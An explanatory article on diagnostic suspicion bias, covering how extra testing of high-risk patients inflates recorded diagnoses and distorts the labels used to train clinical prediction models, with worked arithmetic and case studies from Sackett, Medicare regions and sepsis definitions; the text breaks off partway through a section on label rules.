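# Diagnostic suspicion bias in clinical data: how extra testing of high-risk patients distorts the labels that predictive models learn from

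## How a doctor's suspicion becomes a recorded diagnosis

Diagnostic suspicion bias is a distortion in medical data that arises when knowledge of a patient's exposures or other illnesses changes how intensively doctors look for a disease or how they interpret what they find. Epidemiologists began to examine it in the 1970s as a hazard for research into the causes of disease. It now matters just as much to people who build predictive models from health records. A predictive model is a computer program that takes in facts about a patient, such as age, blood pressure and past illnesses, and estimates the chance that the patient has a given disease. Its builders fit it to data from thousands of past patients. Each patient has a label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict, such as "has the disease". When the labels depend partly on who got tested, the model learns patterns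 of testing as well as patterns of disease.

### From risk factor to label

Two hypothetical women of 55 come to the same emergency department with the same vague chest discomfort. Both have a narrowed coronary artery. The first smokes and has diabetes and high blood pressure, while the second has none of these risk factors. The first woman's doctor immediately suspects heart disease and orders repeated blood tests and a scan of the coronary arteries. The scan shows the narrowing, the doctor records coronary artery disease, and the hospital's billing system converts the diagnosis into a standard code. The second woman has a single electrocardiogram, which looks normal, so she goes home with advice about acid reflux, and her record contains no code for heart disease.

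Later, a team that wants to predict coronary disease extracts both records and searches them for the code. It labels the first woman 1 in the training data and the second 0.

Extra testing of high-risk patients is familiar in emergency medicine. Morgenstern (2018), in *Diagnostic suspicion bias*, notes that a patient with several coronary risk factors may get a very extensive workup even when the chest pain is atypical, and that research on the resulting data can lean towards the traditional risk factors and hide others. Smoking and diabetes do raise the risk of coronary disease, so the doctor's suspicion is sound. The distortion is hard to spot because the model learns a true association but exaggerates it.

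The last step of the chain is particularly harmful because a 0 in the training data can now mean either that a patient's scan was clear or that the patient never had the scan. *A narrative review on the validity of electronic health record-based research* warns that researchers who treat the absence of a diagnostic code as the absence of disease may bias their results.

### Two halves of one definition

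The classic definition of diagnostic suspicion bias comes from *Bias in Analytic Research* (Sackett, 1979), in which the clinical epidemiologist David Sackett drew on a catalogue of 35 biases that arise in sampling and measurement. He wrote that knowledge of a subject's earlier exposure to a supposed cause "may influence both the intensity and the outcome of the diagnostic process". He counted ethnicity, taking a certain drug, having a second disorder and being present in an epidemic as exposures. He listed the bias under errors of measurement in the body of the paper and under errors in selecting a study sample in the appendix. Both classifications fit, because a case that no one looks for stays out of the data, and suspicion can also lead a doctor to misread findings and misclassify a patient who is already in it.

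Sackett uses bladder cancer in the rubber industry to illustrate how suspicion affects the intensity of the search. By the 1970s doctors knew that rubber work was a suspected cause. In a 1976 paper in *The Lancet*, Fox and White worried that this knowledge was shaping the statistics, and tried to determine whether the figures understated bladder cancer among men in other occupations. The entry *Diagnostic suspicion bias* in the online Catalog of Bias explains how such knowledge could affect the figures. Workers who learn that they have handled a carcinogen may see a doctor sooner or attend screening more readily, and medical staff who know of the exposure may order different tests and order them faster.

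The suspicion about rubber work had a real basis, though. In an evaluation reproduced by INCHEM (1982), the International Agency for Research on Cancer judged bladder cancer "clearly excessive" in British rubber workers employed before 1950. It found no apparent increase among those who started later, and attributed much of the difference to the industry's withdrawal in 1949 of certain antioxidants containing 2-naphthylamine. McElvenny, Mueller and colleagues (2018), in *British rubber and cable industry cohort*, followed male workers from 1967 to 2015 and counted 16% more bladder cancer deaths than national rates would predict. The excess appeared only in men who had worked with antioxidants containing naphthylamines. The same statistics can therefore reflect both a true hazard and an uneven search for disease. The extra checking can also continue after the hazard has been removed. A doctor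 who still checked every rubber worker with special care in 1975 would have been checking many men hired after the dangerous antioxidants were withdrawn.

The reading of findings is a separate matter, and Catalog of Bias illustrates it with the diagnosis of schizophrenia in American hospitals. The underlying study is by Eack and colleagues (2012), in *Interviewer-Perceived Honesty as a Mediator of Racial Disparities*. They analysed structured interviews with 215 African American and 537 white inpatients, all with a severe mental illness. The structure of the interviews should have made the search about equally thorough for everyone. Even so, 45% of the African American patients received a diagnosis of schizophrenia, against 19% of the white patients. (The paper's "more than three times as likely" fits the odds; the percentages themselves differ by a factor of about 2.4.)

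Differences in social background and symptoms accounted for a modest part of the racial gap in diagnosis. The interviewers had also recorded whether each patient seemed to be answering honestly, and when Eack and colleagues adjusted for this, the gap shrank substantially. No other factor linked race to diagnosis as consistently. This evidence is only suggestive, because guardedness can itself be a symptom of psychosis, and an interviewer might mistake it for dishonesty in a patient who has schizophrenia.

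A comparison with blinded experts gives better evidence that clinicians interpret symptoms differently depending on the patient's race. *Influence of Patient Race and Ethnicity on Clinical Assessment* covered 610 psychiatric patients at six academic medical centres. Among clinicians who knew the patient's race, the odds of diagnosing schizophrenia were 2.7 times as high for African American patients as for white patients (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 5.1), even after adjustment for whether blinded experts had found a serious mood disorder. *The weaponization of medicine* describes a meta-analysis by Olbert and colleagues in which Black Americans were about 2.4 times as likely as white Americans to be diagnosed with schizophrenia. Structured interviews, which use a standard set of questions, did not significantly narrow the difference, though they may have had a small effect.

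According to *Current practice in ionizing-radiation health examinations at occupational health institutions in Japan*, doctors who know that a worker has been near radiation may apply a low threshold when they classify a borderline finding. Testing everyone equally would not remove this kind of error, because it puts a doubtful label on someone who had every test.

### Neighbouring terms

Diagnostic suspicion bias is one form of surveillance bias, also called detection bias. Surveillance bias occurs when recorded disease differs between groups because some were examined more than others. *Screening and Surveillance Bias in Cancer* (Tancredi, Cullati and Chiolero, 2023) contrasts such a difference with one that reflects the actual risk of the condition. Surveillance bias can occur even when no one suspects the disease. For example, a CT scan for kidney stones can reveal an unrelated, silent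 disease by chance, as *Surveillance Bias in Cancer Risk After Unrelated Medical Conditions* points out.

Unmasking bias occurs when an exposure that does not cause a disease causes a sign, such as bleeding, that prompts a search for the disease. Sackett's example is the dispute over oestrogen and cancer of the womb lining. Verification bias is an error in the measured accuracy of a test or model that arises when only some patients have their disease status confirmed. In machine learning, selective labels are outcomes known only for people selected by an earlier decision, such as ordering a test.

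Informed presence means that having data in a health record is itself a sign of illness or of concern about illness. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014), in *Hidden in plain sight*, measured this among 10,000 patients who had received anaesthetic services in New York, using the scale on which anaesthetists grade general health from class 1 (healthy) upwards. Patients in class 4, who have severe disease, had about five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, and nearly seven times as many with medication orders. Doctors' expectations add to this. *Promises and pitfalls of electronic health record analysis* observes that general practitioners are less likely to run routine investigations on people who seem healthy or at low risk, even when those people visit regularly.

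### The arithmetic of unequal testing

Let Y be a patient's true disease status, equal to 1 if the patient has the disease, whether or not anyone knows it, and 0 otherwise. Let T be 1 if the patient received the test that could reveal the disease, and 0 otherwise. The dataset shows the recorded diagnosis, which equals Y × T if the test is perfect. It is therefore positive only for patients who have the disease and were tested.

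In a hypothetical example, a condition has no symptoms and affects 100 people in each of two groups of 1,000, one with a known risk factor and one without. Doctors test 80% of the first group and 20% of the second, choosing people at random within each group. They find 80 cases in the first group and 20 in the second. The records therefore show four times as much disease in people with the risk factor, even though the condition is equally common in both groups.

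Suppose instead that the risk factor does matter, and that 20% of the first group and 10% of the second have the condition. With the same testing, the record shows 160 cases in the first group and 20 in the second.

| | With the risk factor | Without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal risk: people with the condition | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Equal risk: recorded diagnoses | 80 | 20 | 4 |
| Doubled risk: people with the condition | 200 | 100 | 2 |
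| Doubled risk: recorded diagnoses | 160 | 20 | 8 |

Both cases follow one rule: the recorded ratio equals the true ratio multiplied by the testing ratio. The testing ratio here is 80% divided by 20%, or 4. To see where the rule comes from, write the chance that a member of a group has a recorded diagnosis as

P(recorded) = P(Y = 1) × P(T = 1 | Y = 1),

where the last term is the share of ill people in that group who get the test. If doctors test at random within the group, ill people get the test as often as anyone else, and the last term is simply the group's testing rate. Dividing one group's result by the other's gives the rule.

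Doctors do not test at random, so overall testing rates can be a misleading guide to how much testing distorts recorded diagnoses. If faint symptoms guide doctors, their tests might reach 90 of the 100 ill people with the risk factor and 60 of the 100 ill people without it. The ratio of recorded diagnoses would then be only 1.5, even if the overall testing rates were 80% and 20%. This ratio depends on the testing rates among ill people. Researchers cannot calculate those rates directly from the record because they don't know which untested people are ill.

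The rule also assumes a perfect test. If the test misses the same share of cases in both groups, the ratio doesn't change. False positives cause more problems. If the test wrongly flags 5% of healthy people, the counts in the equal-risk example rise to 116 and 29. The ratio is still 4, but 36 of the 116 diagnoses in the first group are false. In the doubled-risk example, the counts become 192 and 29, and the ratio falls from 8 to about 6.6.

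How much this matters depends on how obvious a disease's symptoms are. Núñez and Matthews (2025) illustrate this with diabetes in *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*. Diabetes without symptoms is found through routine screening, so its recorded frequency is sensitive to how often people are screened. Diabetes that causes thirst and weight loss is less so, and doctors will almost always identify diabetes that ends in a hyperglycaemic crisis, when blood sugar reaches dangerous levels. In this last case, using the notation above, nearly everyone with Y = 1 eventually has T = 1, and the testing ratio among the ill approaches 1.

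Health records show signs of the same inflation. In a sample of young adults, *Addressing Information Biases Within Electronic Health Record Data* (2024) found a significantly stronger link between asthma and diabetes in the raw records than in estimates from health surveys. Patients with recorded diabetes also used more health care, which would have given doctors more occasions to document either illness. Surveys are an imperfect comparison when respondents can report only what a doctor has told them, but the difference is in the direction expected from the arithmetic.

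### What a model makes of such records

A model trained on the equal-risk example would estimate the risk at 8% for people with the risk factor and 2% for people without it. Both estimates are too low, since the true risk is 10% for everyone, and the difference between them comes entirely from unequal testing. Of the 100 people whose condition is undiagnosed, 80 are in the group that the model ranks as low risk.

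AUC ("area under the curve"), the usual measure of a model's performance, would not reveal this bias. It is the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient with the outcome above a randomly chosen patient without it, counting ties as half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance. In the equal-risk example, a model that uses only the risk factor has an AUC of about 0.66 when scored against recorded diagnoses, but exactly 0.5 when scored against true disease status. It scores above chance on the recorded diagnoses only because the risk factor predicts who gets tested.

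### When selection creates a link

Unequal testing exaggerates links in a record that covers everyone. A different error can arise when researchers study only some of those people, such as those in hospital. If two things have a common effect, called a collider, studying only cases selected by that effect can create a false link between the two.

Sackett shows this with household interviews of 2,784 people from the general population, 257 of whom had been in hospital in the previous six months. In the whole sample, there was almost no link between respiratory disease and disease of the bones and joints. Of the 224 people with respiratory disease, 17 (7.6%) also had bone or joint disease, compared with 184 of the other 2,560 (7.2%). The relative odds, which compare the odds of one disease in people with and without the other, were 1.06, where 1 means no link. Among those who had been in hospital,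 5 of the 20 people with respiratory disease also had bone or joint disease, compared with 18 of the other 237, and the relative odds were 4.06.

People with both diseases were far more likely to have been admitted to hospital (5 of 17, or 29%) than people with one disease or neither (7% to 10%). Hospital admission was the collider, and nothing about the diseases themselves had changed. The exact figure of 4.06 deserves little weight because it rests on five patients. The distortion can also run the other way. In the same interviews, the relative odds linking fatigue with allergic or metabolic disease fell from 1.89 in the population to 0.37 in the hospital group, where only one patient had both.

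A diagnostic test can be a collider too, because risk factors and symptoms both lead to it. Patients with no risk factors who had the coronary scan mostly had some other reason for it, such as severe or typical pain, so they may have narrowed arteries about as often as the scanned smokers and diabetics. A model trained only on scanned patients could then underestimate how much smoking and diabetes matter. Counting every unscanned patient as healthy causes the opposite error.

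### Why unequal testing is often right

Doctors can still be right to test high-risk patients more often. Núñez and Matthews, writing about patients whose treatment leads doctors to monitor them more closely, describe the change in behaviour as more often "expected and appropriate" than a lapse. In the doubled-risk example, a clinic that could afford 1,000 tests for its 2,000 people would find 150 cases if it split the tests evenly between the groups, and 200 if it gave them all to the group with the risk factor.

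The second policy helps more patients but leaves a more misleading record, with 200 diagnoses in one group and none in the other. The mistake is to read that record as if everyone had been tested and conclude that people without the risk factor do not get the disease. One in ten of them has it, but the clinic's records would look the same if none of them did.

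## Telling extra disease from extra testing

When one group has more recorded diagnoses than another, its members may be ill more often, doctors may have examined them more closely, or both. A researcher who knows only the ratio of recorded diagnoses cannot tell how much of the difference comes from extra disease and how much from extra testing. Investigators therefore look for other evidence, such as results from a test that everyone had or a count of deaths.

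### Comparing only people who had the same test

In the 1970s, several studies found that women who took oestrogen after the menopause had endometrial cancer (cancer of the womb lining) far more often than other women. The clinical epidemiologists Ralph Horwitz and Alvan Feinstein suspected unmasking bias, because oestrogen made women bleed and doctors who investigated the bleeding could find small cancers that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

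Horwitz and Feinstein examined the idea with two case-control comparisons at the same institution, and Sackett reproduces their results. A case-control study compares the past exposures of people who have a disease (cases) with those of people who do not (controls). One comparison took women from a tumour registry. The other took only women who had had a hysterectomy or a dilatation and curettage (D&C), in which a doctor scrapes tissue from the womb lining.

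| Source of the women | Cases who had used oestrogen | Controls who had used oestrogen | Relative odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour registry | 45 of 117 (38%) | 7 of 117 (6%) | 9.8 |
| D&C or hysterectomy | 59 of 148 (40%) | 42 of 148 (28%) | 1.7 |

Oestrogen use among the cases was almost the same in both comparisons, so the fall from 9.8 to 1.7 comes from the controls. Among the cases, 79% of oestrogen users had stage I cancer, the earliest stage, compared with 58% of the others. This fits Horwitz and Feinstein's explanation, since earlier detection would produce that pattern, but slower-growing tumours would too.

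George Hutchison and Kenneth Rothman objected in a 1978 editorial, *Correcting a Bias?*, that the remedy of using controls who had had a D&C created a new bias. If oestrogen causes harmless bleeding, and bleeding leads to a D&C, then oestrogen users will be too common among those controls.

Restricting the comparison to women who had a D&C can hide a real risk. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 oestrogen users and 10 of 1,000 non-users have the cancer, and that all 40 bleed, have a D&C and get the right diagnosis. The true relative odds are about 3.1. Now suppose that harmless bleeding also leads to a D&C in 30% of the healthy users (291 women) and 10% of the healthy non-users (99 women). Among women who had the procedure, the relative odds are (30 × 99) ÷ (10 × 291), or about 1.0. The association disappears because the D&C is a collider, meaning that both oestrogen and cancer lead to it.

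Hulka, Grimson and colleagues (1980), in *"Alternative" controls in a case-control study of endometrial cancer and exogenous estrogen*, compared 256 cases with three control groups: 316 women who had come to the hospital for a D&C, 224 other gynaecology patients and 321 women from the community. Oestrogen use was more common among the D&C controls, as Hutchison and Rothman's objection implies. This doesn't settle the dispute on its own, because Horwitz and Feinstein expected the same result, and the two pairs disagreed about which controls gave the fair comparison.

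The size of the original association is a better guide. For detection alone to produce relative odds of 9.8, doctors would have to find the cancer almost ten times as often in users who had it as in non-users who had it. At least nine in ten cancers among non-users would then have to go undiagnosed, which is hard to believe because the disease itself usually causes bleeding.

Later evidence indicated that the hazard was real. In the PEPI trial, whose results on the womb lining were published in 1996, researchers randomly assigned women to one of several hormone treatments or a placebo and took regular biopsies from all of them. About a third of the women on oestrogen alone developed complex or atypical overgrowth of the lining, which can precede cancer, compared with about 1% on placebo. Because all the groups had the same biopsy schedule, unequal testing cannot explain the difference. The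 International Agency for Research on Cancer now classes oestrogen-only menopausal therapy as a cause of endometrial cancer, and *Clinical and Histopathological Correlates of Endometrial Proliferative Lesions in Perimenopausal Women* warns clinicians that oestrogen without enough progesterone raises the risk.

Horwitz and Feinstein were probably right that oestrogen users had some of their cancers found sooner, and the figure of 9.8, which rests on seven exposed controls, may well be too high. But their correction went too far and made a strong cause look weak. Researchers still face the same problem. *Diagnostic Yield of Endometrial Sampling by Age in Premenopausal Women* includes only women whose doctors chose to take a sample, and cautions that this restriction can cause collider bias that statistical adjustment cannot remove.

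### Comparing places

Another approach keeps everyone in the study and compares diagnoses with deaths. Doctors who order more scans record more disease, but the number of deaths does not depend on how many scans find disease. If one region has many more diagnoses than another but about the same death rate, its doctors have probably tested more.

Most of this work uses data from Medicare, the US federal health insurance programme that mainly covers people aged 65 and over. For each region, Welch, Sharp and colleagues (2011) counted how many of nine serious chronic conditions, including cancer, coronary artery disease and congestive heart failure, the average patient had on record. HealthExec's report on their *JAMA* paper quotes three findings. People with more diagnoses were more likely to die. However, regions with more diagnoses per person had much the same death rate as other regions.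 Among patients with the same number of recorded conditions, the death rate fell step by step as the region's diagnosis rate rose.

These findings are compatible if the extra diagnoses go to people with milder disease. Take two hypothetical regions of 1,000 people with the same illnesses and 50 deaths a year each. In one, doctors diagnose only the 100 sickest people, and 30 of them die within the year. In the other, doctors test more and also diagnose 100 people with milder disease, of whom 5 die. The second region has twice as many diagnosed patients, and their death rate is 17.5% instead of 30%, even though the two populations are equally healthy. *Are you really sicker?*, from The Incidental Economist, reproduces a passage in which Welch and colleagues give the same explanation, that the typical diagnosed patient is less sick when there is more testing.

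A region could also have more illness and treat it so well that deaths stay level. Welch and colleagues could not rule this out, because they compared different people in different places at one time. People who move provide a better comparison. Song, Skinner and colleagues (2010), in *Regional Variations in Diagnostic Practices*, sorted 306 US hospital regions into fifths by Medicare spending on patients in their last six months of life, which they used to measure how intensively doctors practised. They followed 51,914 people who moved between 2001 and 2003.

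Before moving, people from the least intensive fifth of regions had similar numbers of diagnoses wherever they were going. Over the study, diagnoses per person rose by 101% among those who moved to a more intensive region, laboratory tests by 74% and imaging by 66%. Among those who moved within the least intensive fifth, diagnoses rose by 62%, and laboratory tests and imaging each rose by 24%. Across all the fifths, the relative risk of death in the first year was 0.94 both for people who moved to more intensive regions and for people who moved to less intensive ones.

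Song and colleagues acknowledged that they could not confirm the new diagnoses were correct or rule out differences in health at the time of the move. Their counts of diagnoses also leave out 49,431 movers who died within three years, who were presumably among the sickest. A similar death rate does not prove that the extra testing was useless, since a diagnosis can lead to treatment that relieves symptoms without prolonging life.

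Finkelstein, Gentzkow and colleagues (2017), in *Adjusting Risk Adjustment*, estimated how much of the difference in measured health between regions comes from doctors' habits. They used the change in people's measured health in a narrow window around a move. A person's underlying health rarely changes much in the week of a move, so a sudden change that depends on the destination suggests a difference in doctors' practices. The researchers attributed 50% of the geographic variation in measured health to local diagnostic practice, which includes both finding disease and recording it.

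The other half of the regional difference remained after correction. Medicare's risk scores, which predict a patient's costs from recorded diagnoses, made people in McAllen, Texas, look 25% sicker than people in El Paso before correction and 15% sicker after it. Finkelstein and colleagues also found that regions with worse underlying health tended to have doctors who diagnosed more intensively. As with the smoker with chest pain, the extra testing follows a real difference in risk and exaggerates it.

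The exaggeration can cause a new error when researchers adjust for illness. Wennberg, Staiger and colleagues (2013), in *Observational intensity bias associated with illness adjustment*, studied 5.2 million Medicare patients and measured how often doctors saw people in the last six months of life, when patients are about equally ill everywhere. Regional averages ranged from 10 to 59 visits. The visit rate was not correlated with regional death rates, but it accounted for about half of the regional variation in recorded illness.

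Death rates, adjusted for age, sex and race, were nearly equal in the fifth of regions with the fewest visits (51.0 per 1,000) and the fifth with the most (50.0). When Wennberg and colleagues also adjusted for recorded illness in the standard way, the rates became 56.3 and 46.4. The death rate in the most-visited regions now appeared about 18% lower, because their patients had more illness on record. Correcting the illness scores for visit rates removed most of this gap. The corrected scores also explained 21–24% of the regional variation in death rates, compared with 10–12% for the original scores. This is good evidence of bias in measures of deadly illness, but death rates can't be used to tell whether a region has more arthritis or migraine.

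Diagnoses can also be compared with deaths over time. Tancredi and colleagues do this for "scrutiny-dependent" cancers, whose recorded frequency depends heavily on how hard doctors look for them. These include thyroid, prostate, breast and kidney cancers, and melanoma. Recorded prostate cancer in the United States rose sharply in the early 1990s, after doctors began screening with a blood test for prostate-specific antigen. It fell after a national panel advised in 2012 against routine screening. Deaths did not track either change.

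These extra cancers are usually real under the microscope, but many are overdiagnosed, meaning they would never have harmed the patient. Labeling such a thyroid tumor as cancer is correct, but misleading if the label is taken to mean harmful disease. Trends in deaths can also mislead. Melanoma diagnoses have risen in many countries while deaths have stayed level or fallen, but Tancredi and colleagues note that new treatments have probably helped to hold deaths down. They recommend also tracking advanced cancers, since a better drug for late-stage disease does not change how many people reach that stage.

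### Comparing hospitals

Hospitals differ in how readily they scan patients, so researchers can directly compare rates of testing with rates of diagnosis. Karl Bilimoria and colleagues did this in 2013, in *Evaluation of Surveillance Bias and the Validity of the Venous Thromboembolism Quality Measure*. Venous thromboembolism is a blood clot that forms in a vein, often in the leg, and can travel to the lungs. It is a common complication of surgery, and official US ratings treated a high clot rate as a sign of poor care.

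Bilimoria and colleagues used Medicare claims for more than 950,000 surgical discharges to divide nearly 2,800 hospitals into quarters by how often they scanned patients for clots. The quarter that scanned least performed 32 scans per 1,000 discharges and recorded 5.0 clots per 1,000, after adjustment for patients' risk. The quarter that scanned most performed 167 scans per 1,000 and recorded 13.5 clots per 1,000. Hospitals with better scores for structural quality, such as accreditation and staffing, gave preventive treatment slightly more often but recorded more clots.

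Hospitals might scan more because their patients have more clots, so the correlation alone does not show which causes the other. The yield, or share of tests that come back positive, helps separate the two explanations. These figures work out to roughly one clot for every 6 scans in the quarter of hospitals that scanned least and one for every 12 in the quarter that scanned most. If the hospitals that scanned most were only responding to more patients with swollen legs and breathlessness, their yield should have been about as high as elsewhere. Their lower yield suggests that they also scanned many patients with fainter signs and found clots that other hospitals would have missed. Some of the difference in clot rates could still be real, because the adjustment for risk relied on recorded illnesses, which themselves depend on testing.

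### Following patients after a first diagnosis

A new diagnosis usually leads to many tests soon afterward. If those tests only reveal other diseases that were already present, the rate of recorded cases should jump, then fall below normal for a while, because doctors have already found some of the cases that would have surfaced later. An excess that lasts for years needs a further explanation.

In *Surveillance Bias in Cancer Risk After Unrelated Medical Conditions*, Hemminki and colleagues followed 211,718 Swedish patients from their last recorded diagnosis of urinary stones. They calculated standardised incidence ratios, which are the number of cancers among the patients divided by the number expected from the rates in comparable people without stones.

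| Cancer | First year | Years 1 to 9 | Year 10 onwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| All cancers | 4.70 | 1.31 | 1.24 |
| Kidney | 22.40 | 1.68 | 1.56 |
| Bladder | 14.02 | 1.39 | 1.30 |
| Prostate | 4.89 | 1.17 | 1.22 |
| Breast | 2.46 | 1.27 | 1.28 |

The scans for stones, which cover the abdomen and sometimes the chest, probably revealed tumours that were already there, since stones cannot plausibly raise the risk of breast cancer two and a half times within a year. The size of the tumours supports this. Of the kidney cancers that doctors found in the first year and graded by size, 60% were in the smallest categories, compared with 46% of all kidney cancers. Some of the spike may have a different explanation, because an undiagnosed kidney or bladder tumour can cause the blood in the urine that leads to an examination for stones.

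The excess after the first year is harder to interpret. It amounts to about 3,900 more cancers than expected, compared with about 3,300 in the first year, because the later ratios, though much lower, apply to many more years. Hemminki and colleagues suspected that surveillance continued even past ten years, since stones often recur and bring patients back to doctors. Their own check gave this idea little support. Among patients first treated in hospital before 2000, the cancer ratio was 1.13 for those with no later outpatient visits for stones and 0.98 for those with at least one. However, the data did not include primary care visits, and stones and cancer share some causes, notably obesity and diabetes.

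An exchange in the journal *Cancers* in 2026 concerned the same question. *Cancer Association in Patients with Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases* (Giordani, Pirtoli and colleagues, 2026) used Italian hospital records to compare 54,896 patients who had conditions such as rheumatoid arthritis and lupus with 301,126 patients admitted for injuries or poisoning. The odds ratio for a first cancer was 1.83 in the first year of follow-up, fell to 1.53, 1.40 and 1.37 in the next three years, and was still 1.20 from the fifth year onwards. Giordani and colleagues thought the pattern suggested that inflammation drives cancer, and that anti-inflammatory treatment might explain the decline, though they also mentioned closer surveillance.

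Gumustepe and Gumustepe (2026), in *Interpreting the Early Cancer Peak in Immune-Mediated Inflammatory Diseases*, replied that the early peak had several other possible causes. Patients with these diseases have repeated blood tests and scans, especially before and during treatment that suppresses the immune system, while people with a broken leg may not. An undiagnosed cancer can also provoke the immune system and cause joint or muscle symptoms. Follow-up began with a hospital stay in 2018, but some patients had been diagnosed with their immune disease up to five years earlier, so the "first year" was not necessarily the first year of the disease. The records also lacked information on smoking, which raises the risk of both lung cancer and some forms of rheumatoid arthritis.

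In their *Reply to Gumustepe, A.; Gumustepe, E.* (2026), Giordani and colleagues accepted that surveillance probably contributed to the early peak. They argued that it could not explain the whole pattern, because an excess due to detection alone should disappear once doctors have diagnosed the backlog of hidden cancers.

This argument holds for a single burst of testing. It is weaker for patients whose doctors monitor them for life, because each year's scans can find that year's hidden tumours sooner and can keep finding harmless ones that nobody would otherwise have noticed. The types of cancer are better evidence that surveillance was not the only cause. Breast cancer diagnoses depend on how closely doctors look, yet patients with inflammatory disease had no clear excess of them (odds ratio 1.10, 95% confidence interval 0.98 to 1.25), and those with rheumatoid arthritis had slightly fewer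 than the comparison group. Leukaemia and lymphoma, which disturbed immune cells could plausibly cause, were about twice as common. Lung cancer was 1.74 times as common, but without data on smoking that figure is weak evidence that inflammation was the cause. The lasting ratio of 1.20 probably includes some extra disease, but the Italian records cannot show how much.

Gumustepe and Gumustepe suggested repeating the analysis without the cancers found in the first 12 to 24 months. This common safeguard removes much of the initial burst of diagnoses. As Hemminki and colleagues point out, it also excludes genuine cases, and it doesn't correct for monitoring that continues after that period.

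### Which pattern supports which explanation

The two explanations predict different things about the same group of patients:

| What to compare | If doctors looked harder | If the group has more disease |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths and advanced disease | Similar to other groups | Higher than in other groups |
| Severity at diagnosis | Milder cases, smaller tumours | As severe as elsewhere, or worse |
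| Yield of testing | Falls as testing rises | Holds steady or rises |
| Time since a first diagnosis | Early spike, then a ratio of 1 or below | Excess continues after extra monitoring stops |
| Kinds of disease | Mostly those that doctors must look for | Also those with unmistakable symptoms |
| People who move | Diagnoses change with the new doctors | Diagnoses stay at the person's earlier level |

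Each of these comparisons can mislead on its own, so several should agree before anyone draws a firm conclusion. For example, good treatment can keep deaths low in a group that really is sicker, and a slowly progressing disease can be mild at diagnosis for reasons unrelated to testing.

When a high-risk group has both more disease and more testing, an outcome that is rarely missed can help estimate how much each contributes to the extra diagnoses. Suppose people with diabetes have four times as many recorded narrowings of the coronary arteries as other people, but only twice as many heart attacks severe enough to put them in hospital. If diabetes raises the risk of both in the same proportion, the true ratio for narrowing is 2, and extra scanning accounts for the remaining factor of 2. But if diabetes also makes a heart attack more likely in someone whose arteries are already narrowed, the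 true ratio for narrowing is below 2, and scanning accounts for more of the difference.

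## Tracing how the labels were made and who was tested

A team can look for signs of unequal testing before it trains a model on health records. It can first write out the rule that produces the labels, then check whether extra tests lead to extra positives, and then compare how often doctors tested different groups and how often those tests came back positive.

### Step 1: Write out the label rule

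A label rule can use a diagnosis code, an abnormal test result or a combination of several kinds of evidence. The team should write the rule exactly as its software applies it and list every decision someone had to make before a patient could count as positive.

No single test confirms sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, so researchers find cases with rules. *Sepsis in silico* (Al-Sultani, Inglis and colleagues, 2025) reviews many of them. The simplest rules search for diagnosis codes. A patient with sepsis gets the right code only if a doctor recognises the condition and names it in the notes, and a hospital coder translates the notes correctly. Coders can miss a case if the doctor writes "SIRS", an older term for widespread inflammation. Awareness of sepsis and financial incentives also affect how often it is coded. The US public health agency CDC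 (2018) reports that coded sepsis became more common and less deadly between 2009 and 2014, while a definition based on clinical data showed no change in frequency or death rate.

That clinical definition, the Adult Sepsis Event, requires signs of a serious infection together with signs of a failing organ. Its criteria, which *Prevalence of Antibiotic-Resistant Pathogens in Culture-Proven Sepsis* also uses, are often called objective, yet every one of them depends on a clinician's decision:

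| Part of the rule | What a clinician must decide first |
|---|---|
| Blood culture order | That infection is likely enough to look for bacteria in the blood |
| At least four consecutive days of new antibiotics | To start treatment and to continue it |
| Drugs that raise blood pressure, or mechanical ventilation | That the patient should have intensive treatment |
| Abnormal creatinine, bilirubin, platelets or lactate | To order the blood test |

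The rule requires that a culture be ordered, not that it come back positive, so a patient whose doctor never suspects infection is labelled negative, however ill. *The Diagnostic Utility of Fever in Patients With Suspected Sepsis* found that about a third of patients with a fever had a blood culture ordered, compared with 10% of those without a fever, so sepsis without fever is less likely to be labelled. A US payment programme also requires cultures for all patients who meet its sepsis criteria, as Ryder, Cawcutt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Are SEP-1 and blood culture stewardship at odds?*. *The future of healthcare‐associated infection surveillance* adds that the treatment criteria bias the definition towards patients who are eligible for aggressive treatment and have access to intensive care.

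When researchers compared the Adult Sepsis Event definition with a review of medical records, it identified 69.7% of sepsis cases, and 70.4% of the cases it flagged were correct. These figures may be too high, because the reviewers could not see the results of tests that nobody ordered. Many prediction models still take their labels from definitions of this kind, which make untested patients "negative by definition" (Chang, Sjoding and Wiens, 2022, *Disparate Censorship & Undertesting*).

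Acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, depends on repeated testing. The usual definition comes from KDIGO, an international guideline group, and uses creatinine, a waste product that the kidneys clear from the blood. A patient has acute kidney injury if any of these is true:

- creatinine rises by at least 0.3 mg/dL within 48 hours;
- creatinine rises to at least 1.5 times its baseline within seven days;
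- urine output stays below 0.5 mL per kilogram of body weight per hour for six hours.

Someone must therefore order two creatinine tests close enough together, or measure urine hourly. Doctors do this more for some patients than for others, as guidelines recommend. The *AACC Guidance Document on Laboratory Investigation of Acute Kidney Injury* (El-Khoury, Hoenig and colleagues, 2021) advises monitoring after major surgery, during treatment with drugs that can harm the kidneys, and in people with diabetes or advanced kidney, liver or heart disease, with the frequency of tests matched to the risk. This is sensible care, but it gives patients with known risk factors more opportunities to meet the definition of acute kidney injury.

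The researchers who build the dataset also choose the baseline. *A Critical Reassessment of the Kidney Risk Caused by Tetrastarch Products* cites a comparison in which the frequency of kidney injury was 13.7% with the first result after admission as the baseline, 25.5% with the latest outpatient result, and 38.3% with a value calculated from an assumed level of kidney function. A team using a "kidney injury" column from an existing dataset needs to know which baseline the researchers used.

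A fixed testing schedule reduces these problems without removing them. *AKI and Mortality in Children Hospitalized With Malnutrition* planned creatinine tests for every child at admission, within 48 hours, on day 7 and at discharge. Eighteen children still had only one result, ten of them because they died before the second sample, so the researchers had to estimate these children's baselines. A rule that required two results to diagnose AKI would have labelled some of the sickest children negative.

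### Step 2: Check whether more tests create more positives

Many label rules count a patient as positive if any one of several tests is abnormal. Each extra test is then another chance of an error. Suppose a test has 95% specificity, meaning that it correctly clears 95% of people without the disease. If errors are independent, the chance that a healthy person has at least one false positive in n tests is

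1 − 0.95ⁿ.

A healthy patient has a 5% chance of getting a false label if the doctor orders one test, a 23% chance with five tests and a 40% chance with ten.

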